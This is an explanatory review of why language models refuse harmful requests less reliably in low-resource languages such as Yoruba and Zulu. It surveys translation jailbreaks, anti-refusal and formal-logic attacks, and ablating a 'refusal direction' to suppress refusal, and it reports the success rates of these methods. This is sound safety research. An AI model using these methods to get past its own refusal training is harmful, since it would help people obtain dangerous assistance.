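# Shared cross-lingual concepts and language-invariant refusal in language models

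## What would it mean to refuse the same request in every language?

A chatbot's refusals are language-invariant if faithfully translating a request into another language never changes whether the chatbot refuses it. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and other harms. Most of that training is in English, and in some other languages the refusals largely disappear.

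Yoruba, with about 42 million speakers in Nigeria, Benin and Togo, is one such language. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and native speakers graded a sample of the replies. One request got a safe reply in English and a harmful one in Yoruba, although a bilingual reader would see both versions as the same request. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, refused 47% of the English requests and 1% of the Yoruba ones, and the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba.

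A missing refusal is not always a safety failure, though, because the model may not have understood the request. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, refused none of the Yoruba requests, but it showed understanding of only 8% of them, and some of its replies repeated the prompt repeatedly. GPT-4o mini is stronger evidence of a safety failure because it showed understanding of 72% of the requests and almost never refused.

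### Some background

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest Llama 2 model). The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that model, and every layer adds something to it. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, describe this as repeated addition. For a single token,

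$$h_k = h_{k-1} + u_k,$$

where $h_k$ is the token's vector after layer $k$, and $u_k$ is what that layer adds, which depends on that token and all the tokens before it. The running total is the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the model's activations there. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. A refusal is, mechanically, a high probability on openings such as "Sorry", so researchers who want to know why a model refuses usually look at the last tokens of the prompt.

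A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1 in the same space, and the projection of an activation onto it is the dot product $s = h^\top v$: one number, which measures how far the activation extends along $v$. The usual recipe for finding an interesting direction is the difference in means. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, average the activations on harmful prompts, average those on harmless prompts, and subtract the second from the first. If harmful prompts then have reliably larger projections, $s$ works as a harmfulness score. Two edits test whether the direction also does something:

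$$h \leftarrow h - v v^\top h \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \leftarrow h + \lambda v.$$

The left-hand edit, ablation, sets the projection onto $v$ to zero and changes nothing else. The right-hand edit, addition, increases the projection by $\lambda$. When ablation suppresses refusal and addition induces it, $v$ is a refusal direction. A direction can predict harmfulness without causing refusal, so it is useful to distinguish harmfulness directions from refusal directions, even when one vector is both.

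Reading or editing activations requires access to the model's weights, so nearly all the internal evidence comes from open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters. This evidence may not hold for the much larger commercial models.

Refusal training comes after the model has learned language from a large amount of text. Developers train it on example prompts with the replies they want (supervised fine-tuning, SFT), or on judgements about which of two replies is better (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF, and the simpler direct preference optimisation, DPO). These are all text-level methods. They specify which replies should follow which prompts, but not how the model should produce those replies internally.

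A jailbreak is a modified prompt that gets a model to give an on-topic answer to a request its training should have made it refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced many jailbreaks to what they called mismatched generalization. A model learns language from text that is far more varied than its safety training, so it can follow instructions in forms for which it never saw an example refusal. Their clearest example was Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, but they also listed translation into another language.

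Language models are trained on more text in some languages than in others. Developers rarely publish the amounts, so researchers use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a proxy. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, count a language as high-resource if its share is above 1% and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. These labels vary between papers. Polish is high-resource by this rule, but Wang and colleagues put it among the mid- and low-resource languages.

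For commercial chatbots, bare translation is a weaker jailbreak than it was in 2023. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent single translated requests in four African languages to seven commercial models. Only DeepSeek's gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with a peak of 17.4% in isiZulu. GPT-4o mini was among the seven, and its low rate is hard to reconcile with its 41% in Yoruba in the study by Anyanwu and colleagues. The two studies differ too much to resolve the discrepancy. Marx and Dunaiski did not test Yoruba and kept only 47 prompts after a quality filter, and a quarter of Anyanwu and colleagues' requests concern ethnic and cultural stereotypes, which models refuse less often even in English. The gap has narrowed for some models and languages but has not closed.

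### The definition, and why it is not enough

Let $R(x) = 1$ if the model refuses request $x$, and $R(x) = 0$ if it does not. Refusal is language-invariant when

$$R(x) = R(T(x)) \quad \text{for every request } x \text{ and every faithful translation } T.$$

Comparing refusals across languages requires faithful translation. If a translation softens or garbles a request, it changes what the person is asking for, so a different response doesn't show that the model treats the same request differently. Anyanwu and colleagues had a native linguist correct machine drafts of the Yoruba and told all translators not to reduce the severity of any prompt. Poor translation can make a model look safer than it is. Marx and Dunaiski found that in long conversations, machine-translated isiZulu and isiXhosa drew fewer harmful answers than English but more gibberish, and the harmful share rose by about 12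 percentage points when native speakers took over.

Faruna (2026) reports in *LSR* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refuses about 90% of harmful requests in English and about 55% in Yoruba. But the English requests are blunt, while the Yoruba ones are framed as folklore, history or fiction, and there are only 14 of each. Because both the language and the framing change, the comparison doesn't test $R(x) = R(T(x))$, though it is a fair test of whether a model refuses harmful requests despite local framings.

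Assigning a value to $R$ also requires care, because some replies neither refuse nor answer the request. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, where the model misses the point or talks about something else. A model that responds to a harmful Yoruba request with a string of greetings has not refused, so it breaks invariance under the bare definition, even though it gave no help with the request. The solution is to report comprehension alongside refusal and to draw no conclusions about safety in languages where comprehension is very low.

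The equation also compares decisions on pairs of requests, each a request and its translation, while most studies publish only overall refusal rates. If a model refuses a share $p$ of requests in one language and $q$ of the same requests in another, the share of pairs on which its decisions differ lies between $|p - q|$ and the smaller of $p + q$ and $2 - p - q$. For GPT-4o mini, with rates of 47% and 1%, that share is between 46% and 48%, assuming that the graded samples held the same requests in both languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a smaller gap, with 69% in English and 55% in Yoruba, but its decisions could differ on anywhere from 14% to 76% of pairs. Similar rates are therefore necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

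The larger problem is that a model can satisfy the equation without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refuses everything does so, with $R(x) = 1$ for all $x$, and so does a model that refuses nothing. A model must therefore also separate harmful from harmless requests correctly. Aziz and colleagues measure this with selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, which is zero for both of these models. Across three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and six low-resource languages, they found 43.9% refusal of harmful prompts and 9.8% of harmless ones, a selectivity of about 34 points.

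A model that correctly separated harmful from harmless requests in every language would also be invariant, but checking correct separation takes a lot of work because someone has to decide, language by language, what counts as harmful. Checking invariance requires only translations, and an invariant model behaves as well or as badly in other languages as it does in English. If the model decides wrongly on a share $\varepsilon$ of English requests, and its decision changes under translation for a share $\delta$, then it decides wrongly on at most $\varepsilon + \delta$ of the translated requests, provided that translation does not alter whether a request is harmful. A developer who has worked hard to reduce $\varepsilon$ therefore has reason to keep $\delta$ small too.

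### An argument in four premises

One way to make $\delta$ small would be to tie refusal to something inside the model that does not depend on the language. The argument that this should work depends on four premises.

1. A model maps a request and its translation to similar internal states.
2. Harmfulness is part of what those states share.
3. The shared part can trigger refusal.
4. Closeness between internal states tracks human equivalence, where two requests are human-equivalent if a competent reader of both would say that they ask for the same thing.

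The first three claims describe a mechanism by which a model that refuses a request in one language could also refuse it in another. The fourth is about whether people would want that mechanism. Any one of the four could be false while the others are true.

The clearest evidence against the first premise, that a request and its translation produce similar internal states, would be a model in which, at every layer, a request is no closer to its own translation than to unrelated requests in the other language. Finding that activations cluster by language is not enough, because each activation could be the sum of a part for the meaning and a constant offset for the language, $h = m(x) + o_\ell$. A plot would then show a separate cluster for each language, with the meanings arranged the same way inside every cluster. A difference in means taken within one language cancels the offset. *The Illusion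 of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports compact, language-specific clusters for Hausa, Twi and Amharic in open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but that finding alone does not refute the first premise.

Their other measurement cuts deeper, because it concerns harmfulness. They took the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English, $r^{en}$, and the same difference in a target language, $r^{\ell}$, and computed how much of the first survives in the second:

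$$\text{retained component} = \frac{(r^{en})^\top r^{\ell}}{(r^{en})^\top r^{en}} \times 100.$$

For most pairs of language and model, harmful and harmless prompts were less than 10% as far apart along the English direction as they are in English, and the value was sometimes negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of 18 languages, also provides evidence against a shared notion of harm. It reports that the activations that carry harmfulness in the lowest-resource languages are nearly at right angles to their English counterparts.

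A small gap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts does not yet refute the premise, because harmful prompts can still rank above harmless ones if scores vary even less within each group. Aziz and colleagues found that a direction pooled from ten high-resource languages does separate harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, including Swahili and Amharic. The premise would be false for a given language if no direction learned from other languages ranked its harmful prompts above its harmless ones better than chance.

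Separation alone cannot show whether the shared part triggers refusal. Testing that requires adding or removing the direction and observing the replies. When Wang and colleagues removed a direction found in English, compliance rose in every language they tried, even Yoruba, where the models already complied with most harmful requests. The damaging result would be a language whose harmful prompts score high but still get no refusals, no matter how much of the direction is added. Aziz and colleagues found some individual prompts like that, though adding the direction did restore refusal in many low-resource settings. *Minionese* distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, the model represents the harm, but it registers too weakly on the refusal direction. In the second, which occurs when the attacker writes a non-Latin language in Latin letters, the representation of harm collapses earlier,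 leaving nothing for refusal to act on. Only the first kind bears on the third premise.

The last premise can fail in two ways. If the model represents requests that people count as the same far apart, it will fail to refuse some of them. It may also represent requests that people count as different close together, such as a question about committing a crime and one about preventing it, and then a refusal tied to that region will turn away harmless users. Testing with translations can reveal only the missed refusals, because people count a faithful translation as the same request. Testing for over-refusal requires pairs of requests that are similar in topic and wording but differ in what the person wants.

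### Two readings of what sharing explains

The idea that shared concepts matter for refusal goes back at least to Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*. They found that a model that refuses a harmful request often answers it when it is rephrased in the past tense, and they asked why refusal training generalizes poorly to the past tense when, they believed, it generalizes well to other languages. They suggested that the same concept has similar representations in different languages, while different tenses need distinct ones. On this account, a model trained to refuse a request in English also refuses it in French because its internal states for the two versions largely coincide.

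They offered this as a hypothesis and did not measure any internal states. The evidence for it was weaker than the text suggests. For shared representations, they relied on Wendler and colleagues, who studied Llama 2 on single-word tasks in Chinese, German, French and Russian, all high-resource languages. Wendler and colleagues could decode the English version of the correct word from the middle layers before the version in the target language appeared. They proposed that these layers work in a "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages but is not itself English. This falls well short of showing that a request in Yoruba has the same internal representation as one in English.

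Andriushchenko and Flammarion cited *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) for the claim that refusal itself carries over between languages. But Li and colleagues trained models to stop continuing text in a toxic way, which is a different skill from declining a request, and they state that earlier work had found limited transfer of safeguards against malicious instructions. Their study does lend the hypothesis some support, because English-only training reduced toxicity more in languages whose sentences the model matched more reliably with their English translations, as one would expect if shared concepts carry the effect.

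Andriushchenko and Flammarion also listed remedies that do not depend on text-level refusal training, among them harmfulness probing and representation rerouting. Rerouting targets the model's harmful output, rather than attaching refusal to a concept that different phrasings of a request share. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They retrain a model so that the internal states behind a harmful output become orthogonal to what they were before, which disrupts the answer while the model is producing it. When preparing the training data, they found it practical to remove the harmful requests and keep only the harmful replies.

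Yang, Liu and colleagues later proposed, in *LASA* (2026), building refusal on shared meaning. They argue that models understand requests across languages, but that safety training doesn't benefit from this understanding because it takes place in "text space" and inherits the language mix of its examples. They locate a semantic bottleneck, the middle layer where activations group most by meaning and least by language, and train the model to refuse based on the activations there.

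Both teams start from the premise that models share concepts across languages, but they use it to explain contrary findings. For Andriushchenko and Flammarion, this sharing is why text-level training succeeds in other languages. For Yang and colleagues, text-level training fails in other languages and leaves the shared concepts unused. These explanations can be tested. If ordinary training already uses the shared concepts, refusal should break down mainly in languages where the model's activations differ from the English ones. A defence that reads those activations should then add little, because in French there is no gap to close, and in a language that the model represents differently there is nothing common to read. If ordinary training leaves the shared concepts unused, there should be languages in which the model's activations clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, yet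 the model answers both. Training from the right layer should help most in those languages.

The first results from Yang and colleagues support their interpretation, but more strongly in one model than in the other. They trained on English, Chinese and Korean only and tested on Swahili. In Qwen2.5-7B, attack success (the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer) was 56% before training. Six text-level methods left it between 44% and 57%, while their own method, which trains from the bottleneck, cut it to 13%. In Llama 3.1 8B, their method cut attack success from 46% to 8%, but two of the text-level methods achieved most of that reduction, bringing it down to 19%.

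## How far does refusal training in one language carry over to others?

A model that learned to refuse mostly from English examples usually refuses in Italian too, but less reliably in Zulu. Two studies from 2023 measured this difference, and people still cite their figures.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests in English, into twelve other languages. They sent every version to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, translated the replies into English and labelled each one by hand as a harmful answer, a refusal or unclear. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1.0% of the requests in English, 0.6% in Italian, 2.3% in Ukrainian and 53% in Zulu.

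The best-known figure from that study, 79%, is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. The average success rate for a single one of these languages was 35%. If every request that succeeded in the other three languages had also succeeded in Zulu, the combined rate would have been 53%, the same as for Zulu alone. If success in each language had been independent of success in the others, it would have been 84%. The actual rate is close to 84%, so which requests the model refused varied a good deal even among languages where refusal was weak.

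In both Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of GPT-4's replies were neither refusals nor answers, often because it just named the language or translated the request. Of the remaining requests, it refused 53% in Guarani but only 14% in Hmong. It handled the two languages about equally badly, so poor comprehension alone doesn't explain how often it refused.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with smaller numbers. Native speakers translated 315 harmful prompts into nine languages to make the MultiJail test set. The tiers are based on each language's share of Common Crawl, with medium-resource languages between 0.1% and 1%. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4 judged unsafe.

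| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

The gap between 10% here and 53% for Zulu is probably mostly due to the choice of languages. Bengali is in both studies, and the same version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 12.7% of the Bengali prompts in MultiJail and 13.3% of those from AdvBench. MultiJail's low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, though Yong and colleagues call Bengali mid-resource. Translation quality seems to matter less. ChatGPT's average rate of harmful answers over the nine languages was 11.2% with machine translations and 10.2% with human ones.

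### What has changed since 2023

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six newer models on the AdvBench requests in ten languages. The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, gave unsafe replies to at most 2% of the requests in any language. GPT-4o's rate in Bengali was 0.8%, compared with 13% for GPT-4 earlier. Developers may have trained against AdvBench, which has been public since 2023, but the two models' rates also stayed at or below 8% in every language on HarmBench, a broader set of 200 requests. The ten languages did not include Zulu, but the peak rate that Marx and Dunaiski found in Zulu in 2026 was about a third of GPT-4's.

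Open models still refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in English. On AdvBench, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 2% of requests in English and 52% in Bengali. Qwen2.5 7B did so for under 1% in English and 51% in Telugu. Even for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the rate rose from 4% to 35%.

Outsiders can't tell how the commercial developers narrowed the gap. They may have added refusals in more languages or filters outside the model, or the models may have become better at the languages. Adding refusals in more languages has worked on a small scale. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 50 English examples and translate them into the nine other languages. Of these examples, 30% were unsafe requests with safe replies and the rest were ordinary questions. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on the resulting 500 pairs cut its unsafe rate from 10.2% to 4.0%. As they raised the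 share of safety examples, the model became safer but did worse on general tests, possibly because most of the safe replies were refusals with only a short explanation.

Developers' safety reports provide little evidence about languages with little text online. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.8% of requests that broke the company's rules, but Anthropic ran those tests only in English. In 2026, the company tested Claude Mythos Preview in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and found minimal differences, but all seven have far more text online than Zulu or Yoruba. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives no refusal rates by language.

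### Mismatched generalization, and what it leaves open

Both 2023 studies explain their results by what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization, which occurs when a model's general training covers a prompt but its safety training doesn't. The most dangerous languages should therefore be those a model knows moderately well. The model understands harmful prompts in Italian and refuses them. It often fails to understand Guarani, which keeps the rate of harmful answers down to 16%. The rate is highest in Zulu, which the model understands better than Guarani but less well than Italian.

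For the same reason, Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would fix the problem. A larger model can follow instructions in more forms, and refusal may be missing in each new form unless safety training expands to cover it. Their remedy was "safety-capability parity", the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Mismatched generalization doesn't predict how far refusal training will carry over to other languages. GPT-4 may have been safe in Italian because its English refusals carried over, or because OpenAI also trained it on Italian refusals, and OpenAI has not published enough to tell which. Yong and colleagues show how translation gets past the safeguards, but acknowledge that they don't explain why. To find out how far refusal training carries over, researchers have to choose the training languages themselves and then test the model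 in others.

### Training in English alone

Li and colleagues tested whether training against toxicity in English carries over to other languages. They used DPO to train six base models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. Then they gave the models toxic openings in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The share of openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 47% to 4% in mGPT, the smallest model, and from 64% to 20% in Llama 3 8B. The larger models may have improved less because Li and colleagues trained only small add-on modules for them, with less than 2% of the parameters.

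They also looked for the mechanism, in mGPT. Part of each transformer layer, the MLP, is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j.$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input from the residual stream, $k_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ detects, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that determines how strongly the neuron fires, and $v_j$ is the vector it adds to the stream. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to spot toxic English comments and found the 100 vectors $v_j$ closest in direction to the classifier's. Of the 100 corresponding neurons, 36 fired when mGPT continued toxic English prompts. Some of their output vectors raised the probability of words on one theme in several languages, such as terms for sex in English, Spanish and Russian. The neurons also fired on toxic prompts in many of the other languages.

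Turning down those 36 neurons, out of 196,608, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO training had turned down the same neurons in every language. This is good causal evidence that English training can work through neurons shared across languages, at least in one small model. The benefit was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's training data. Across languages, the drop in toxicity correlated at 0.73 with how reliably a sentence could be matched to its English translation using mGPT's activations.

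Training for better answers carries over to other languages less reliably. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, trained Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages, on preferences about ordinary requests. They compared DPO, which learns from a fixed set of replies, with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes new replies during training and a separate model scores them. They measured the share of comparisons the trained model won against the original, minus the share it lost.

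After English-only DPO, the trained model led by 18.5 points in English but by only 2.0 in the 22 languages it had not trained on. After English-only RLOO, it led by 9.0 points in English and 7.3 in the other languages, so the improvement was smaller but most of it carried over. Spreading the same 50,000 prompts over five languages raised RLOO's lead in the remaining 18 languages to 19.4 points. The English test had only 200 prompts, so the ratios between English and the other languages are imprecise. Still, both the algorithm and the variety of training languages seem to affect transfer, even when the amount of data stays the same.

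### Refusal training in twelve European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) trained models to refuse, which neither of the earlier experiments did. They used RefusEU, a dataset they built in twelve European languages. Each example has a harmful request, a refusal for the model to prefer and a harmful answer for it to avoid. They started with copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Before the new training, these copies gave harmful answers to 59% and 68% of the test requests, respectively.

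Krasnodębska and colleagues then trained one version of each model on 2,889 English examples and another on 2,889 examples in each of the twelve languages. In the 70B model, English-only training left average attack success at 1.2% in six high-resource languages, including English, but at 9.1% in the six they label low-resource. The highest rate was 19.8%, in Slovenian. Training on all twelve languages lowered the averages to 0.2% and 0.8%. They conclude that training in English alone is not enough.

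For the smaller 8B model, however, English-only training did better than balanced training: it left 2.5% across all twelve languages, compared with 3.5%. The paper's text describes balanced training as the best at both sizes, but its results table contradicts this for the 8B model.

The results favored English even more when separate 8B models were each trained on a single language. In seven of the eleven other languages, training on English examples left fewer harmful answers than training on examples in the language itself. For Latvian, attack success was 6.2% after training in English and 8.1% after training in Latvian. Latvian training transferred poorly to English, where the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of requests.

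Shared concepts alone don't easily explain this asymmetry. If transfer depended only on how similarly the model represents two languages, it should work about equally well in both directions. Perhaps the model learns more from examples in the language it knows best. Or English training may have partly restored an earlier ability to refuse, because Meta had trained both models to refuse before anyone removed the refusal direction.

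Oddly, English-only training worked better in the smaller model, possibly because that model switched to English and refused there. After training, the 8B model often failed to reply in the user's language, and the share of replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always kept to the user's language, so it may have stayed in Slovenian, where its English training had less effect. Consistent with this explanation, Krasnodębska and colleagues report that making a small model keep to the user's language can reduce its safety. An English refusal of a Slovak request still counts as a refusal under the definition of invariance, but it may be useless to the person who asked.

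The balanced training set is twelve times larger than the English-only set, which confounds the comparison between them. But the amount of data can't fully explain the 70B model's results. Training on six high-resource languages used six times as much data as English alone and still left attack success at 5.2% in the other six languages and 11.1% in Slovenian.

A more serious limitation is that every training request was harmful and every preferred reply was a refusal. A model trained this way could learn to refuse everything, and attack success rates wouldn't detect that. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed, which is mildly reassuring, but the test doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

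### What happens under attack

Atil and colleagues tested two jailbreaks as well as plain requests. One jailbreak restates the request in formal logic, and the other adds instructions designed to prevent a refusal. They report that the usual safety ranking of languages reversed. English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe under the logic attack, while Telugu went from third least safe to safest.

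Averaging their HarmBench figures by language group shows that this reversal is far from universal. Each cell below gives the average percentage of unsafe replies, first for four high-resource languages (English, Spanish, German and Chinese) and then for three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu).

| Model | Plain requests | Formal-logic attack | Anti-refusal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
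| GPT-4o | 4 / 6 | 56 / 60 | 21 / 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 / 3 | 8 / 15 | 23 / 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 / 36 | 70 / 27 | 95 / 72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4 / 30 | 54 / 39 | 97 / 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 / 50 | 65 / 38 | 93 / 71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 / 40 | 60 / 43 | 43 / 85 |

The three smallest models show the reversal under both attacks, Llama 3.1 70B under only one, and the commercial models under neither. Atil and colleagues suggest that a model has to be good at a language before an elaborate prompt in that language can work. This matches competing objectives, the other failure Wei and colleagues described. An attack of that kind exploits the model's training to follow instructions, so it works only if the model can follow them.

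Deng and colleagues had found something similar. When they combined an English jailbreak with harmful requests in other languages, ChatGPT gave unsafe responses 81% of the time. When they translated the jailbreak as well, the rate fell to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages.

The lower rates in Telugu are weak evidence of better refusal. Atil and colleagues counted only unsafe replies, not invalid ones, so a garbled reply lowers the rate as much as a refusal does.

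The commercial models' results count more strongly against invariance. On plain HarmBench requests, GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 4% in English and 8% in Bengali. Under the anti-refusal attack, the figures rose to 15% and 82%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe replies in English under the same attack, but 45% in Chinese, a language with plentiful training data. GPT-4o judged all the replies, including its own, but native speakers who labelled samples in nine of the ten languages agreed with one another reasonably well, and judging errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Refusal looked nearly invariant in both models on plain requests but not under the attack, as one would expect if their safety training had covered plain requests in many languages without making refusal equally robust in each.

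### Why the studies reach different verdicts

Li and colleagues conclude that English-only training generalizes across languages, and Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient, but they measured effects of about the same size. Li and colleagues found that English training reduced the toxicity rate by 92% in mGPT and 69% in Llama 3 8B. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that it reduced the attack success rate by 87% in the 70B model's six low-resource languages. These percentages are only roughly comparable because toxicity and attack success are different measures. Still, much of the apparent conflict comes from what each team compared its models with. Li and colleagues used the same models before training, so they could count a 92% reduction as success. Krasnodębska and colleagues used models trained in every language, and by that standard a remaining attack success rate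 of 9% looks like failure.

The behaviours also differ in what they require of the model. Training can make continuations less toxic by weakening a few neurons that promote toxic words in many languages. To refuse, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful and then begin a refusal instead of an answer, and either step could fail in a particular language. Good answers depend partly on fluency and style, which differ between languages. This may be why so little of the improvement from English-only DPO carried over in Aya.

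The choice of languages probably matters most. The scoring tool that Li and colleagues used limited them to high- and mid-resource languages. Dang and colleagues tested only languages that Aya's earlier training had covered. RefusEU includes only European languages written in the Latin alphabet, and its low-resource group includes Polish, which is high-resource by the Common Crawl rule. None of the three experiments tested a language like Zulu or Yoruba, so their encouraging results cover few of the languages where the worst failures occurred.

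The Swahili experiment by Yang and colleagues is the closest thing to a controlled test in such a language. Text-level training barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, but two of the same methods worked fairly well in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference came from the base model, since the training languages and the target language were the same for both.

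## Do multilingual models use the same internal concepts for every language?

Whether refusal training carries over to another language may depend on how far the model already uses the same internal representations for both languages. The case for language-invariant refusal rests on the assumption that a request and its translation produce similar internal states. Experiments mostly support this assumption for the middle layers and for languages the model handles well. Activations nearer the input and output depend much more on the language, and text in a language the model handles very poorly may never produce the shared middle-layer representations.

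### Reading the middle layers as words

A model turns its final vector into next-token probabilities with a matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vector has the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply this step early:

$$p_k = \text{softmax}(U h_k).$$

This technique is the logit lens. It gives the model's prediction as if the model had stopped after layer $k$.

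Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to find English words in the middle layers of the Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word for the model to translate. At each layer, they compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, probability was spread nearly evenly over the vocabulary up to layer 40. From layer 41 to layer 70 the English word dominated, although neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word became more probable than the English word only in the last ten layers.

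The lens detects only the part of $h_k$ that lines up with the rows of $U$, and in the middle layers that part is small, so the lens's output doesn't establish that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. The activations' typical similarity to the vocabulary's vectors was only about 20% of those vectors' similarity to one another, and it rose to 30% as the Chinese word replaced the English one. The rest of the activation could hold the concept itself, in the "concept space" that Wendler and colleagues proposed.

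Some of the detour may also come from how the vocabulary splits words into tokens. When the task was only to copy a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English instead of after it. All the Chinese words in the experiment were single tokens, while most of the Russian and German ones took several.

The results could mean either that the model works in English or that it works in a neutral space whose nearest words are English. A developer could build refusal on either kind of representation. But if the model converted everything into English words, it would lose whatever English can't express, and refusal in other languages would be only as good as the model's internal translation.

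### Swapping activations between prompts

Unlike the logit lens, which only observes the model, activation patching intervenes by copying activations from a run on one prompt (the source) into a run on another (the target). If the model's answer to the target prompt then reflects something in the source prompt, the copied activations must have carried that information.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to find out whether a model stores a concept separately from its language. In their main example, the source prompt asks Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the target prompt asks it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the source prompt into the same position in the target prompt, one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts like these, the answer depended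 on the layer:

| Layer of the swap (0 to 31) | The model's answer | What the copied vector carried |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese | neither the language nor the word |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian | the output language |
| 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian | the output language and the word |

By layer 12, the vector specifies Italian as the output language but doesn't yet specify the word. The language can change while the concept stays the same.

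To change the concept while keeping the language, Dumas and colleagues needed a different patch. They replaced the activations at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onwards. When the replacement began at any layer up to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book".

Even this has two explanations. The copied activations might contain the concept plus separate information about the language. Or they might contain "the German word for book" as an indivisible unit, which the model has learned to translate into Chinese. Averaging tells these apart. If the activation for a word in language $\ell_i$ is a sum, $z_i = z_{\text{book}} + z_{\ell_i}$, then the mean over $k$ languages is

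$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}.$$

Taking the mean preserves the concept and blurs only the language. If concept and language were inseparable, the mean would match no language the model can translate from, and the translations should get worse.

When Dumas and colleagues averaged over prompts with five input languages, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not raise it. They saw the same improvement from using several input languages in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B.

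Including Chinese among the five input languages weakens the test, because the average then contained the model's activations for the Chinese word. A second experiment avoids this problem by having the model write a definition of a word in French, using activations averaged over prompts in other languages, such as Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish. Its definitions were about as good as those it wrote when given the French word.

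These results are strong evidence that activations for the same word in different languages have a common part. They don't show that the common part is language-neutral, because averaging would work equally well if the model turned every input into the English word "book".

### Breaking activations into features

Patching moves whole vectors, which mix many kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder splits them up. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

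$$h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, v_i + \epsilon.$$

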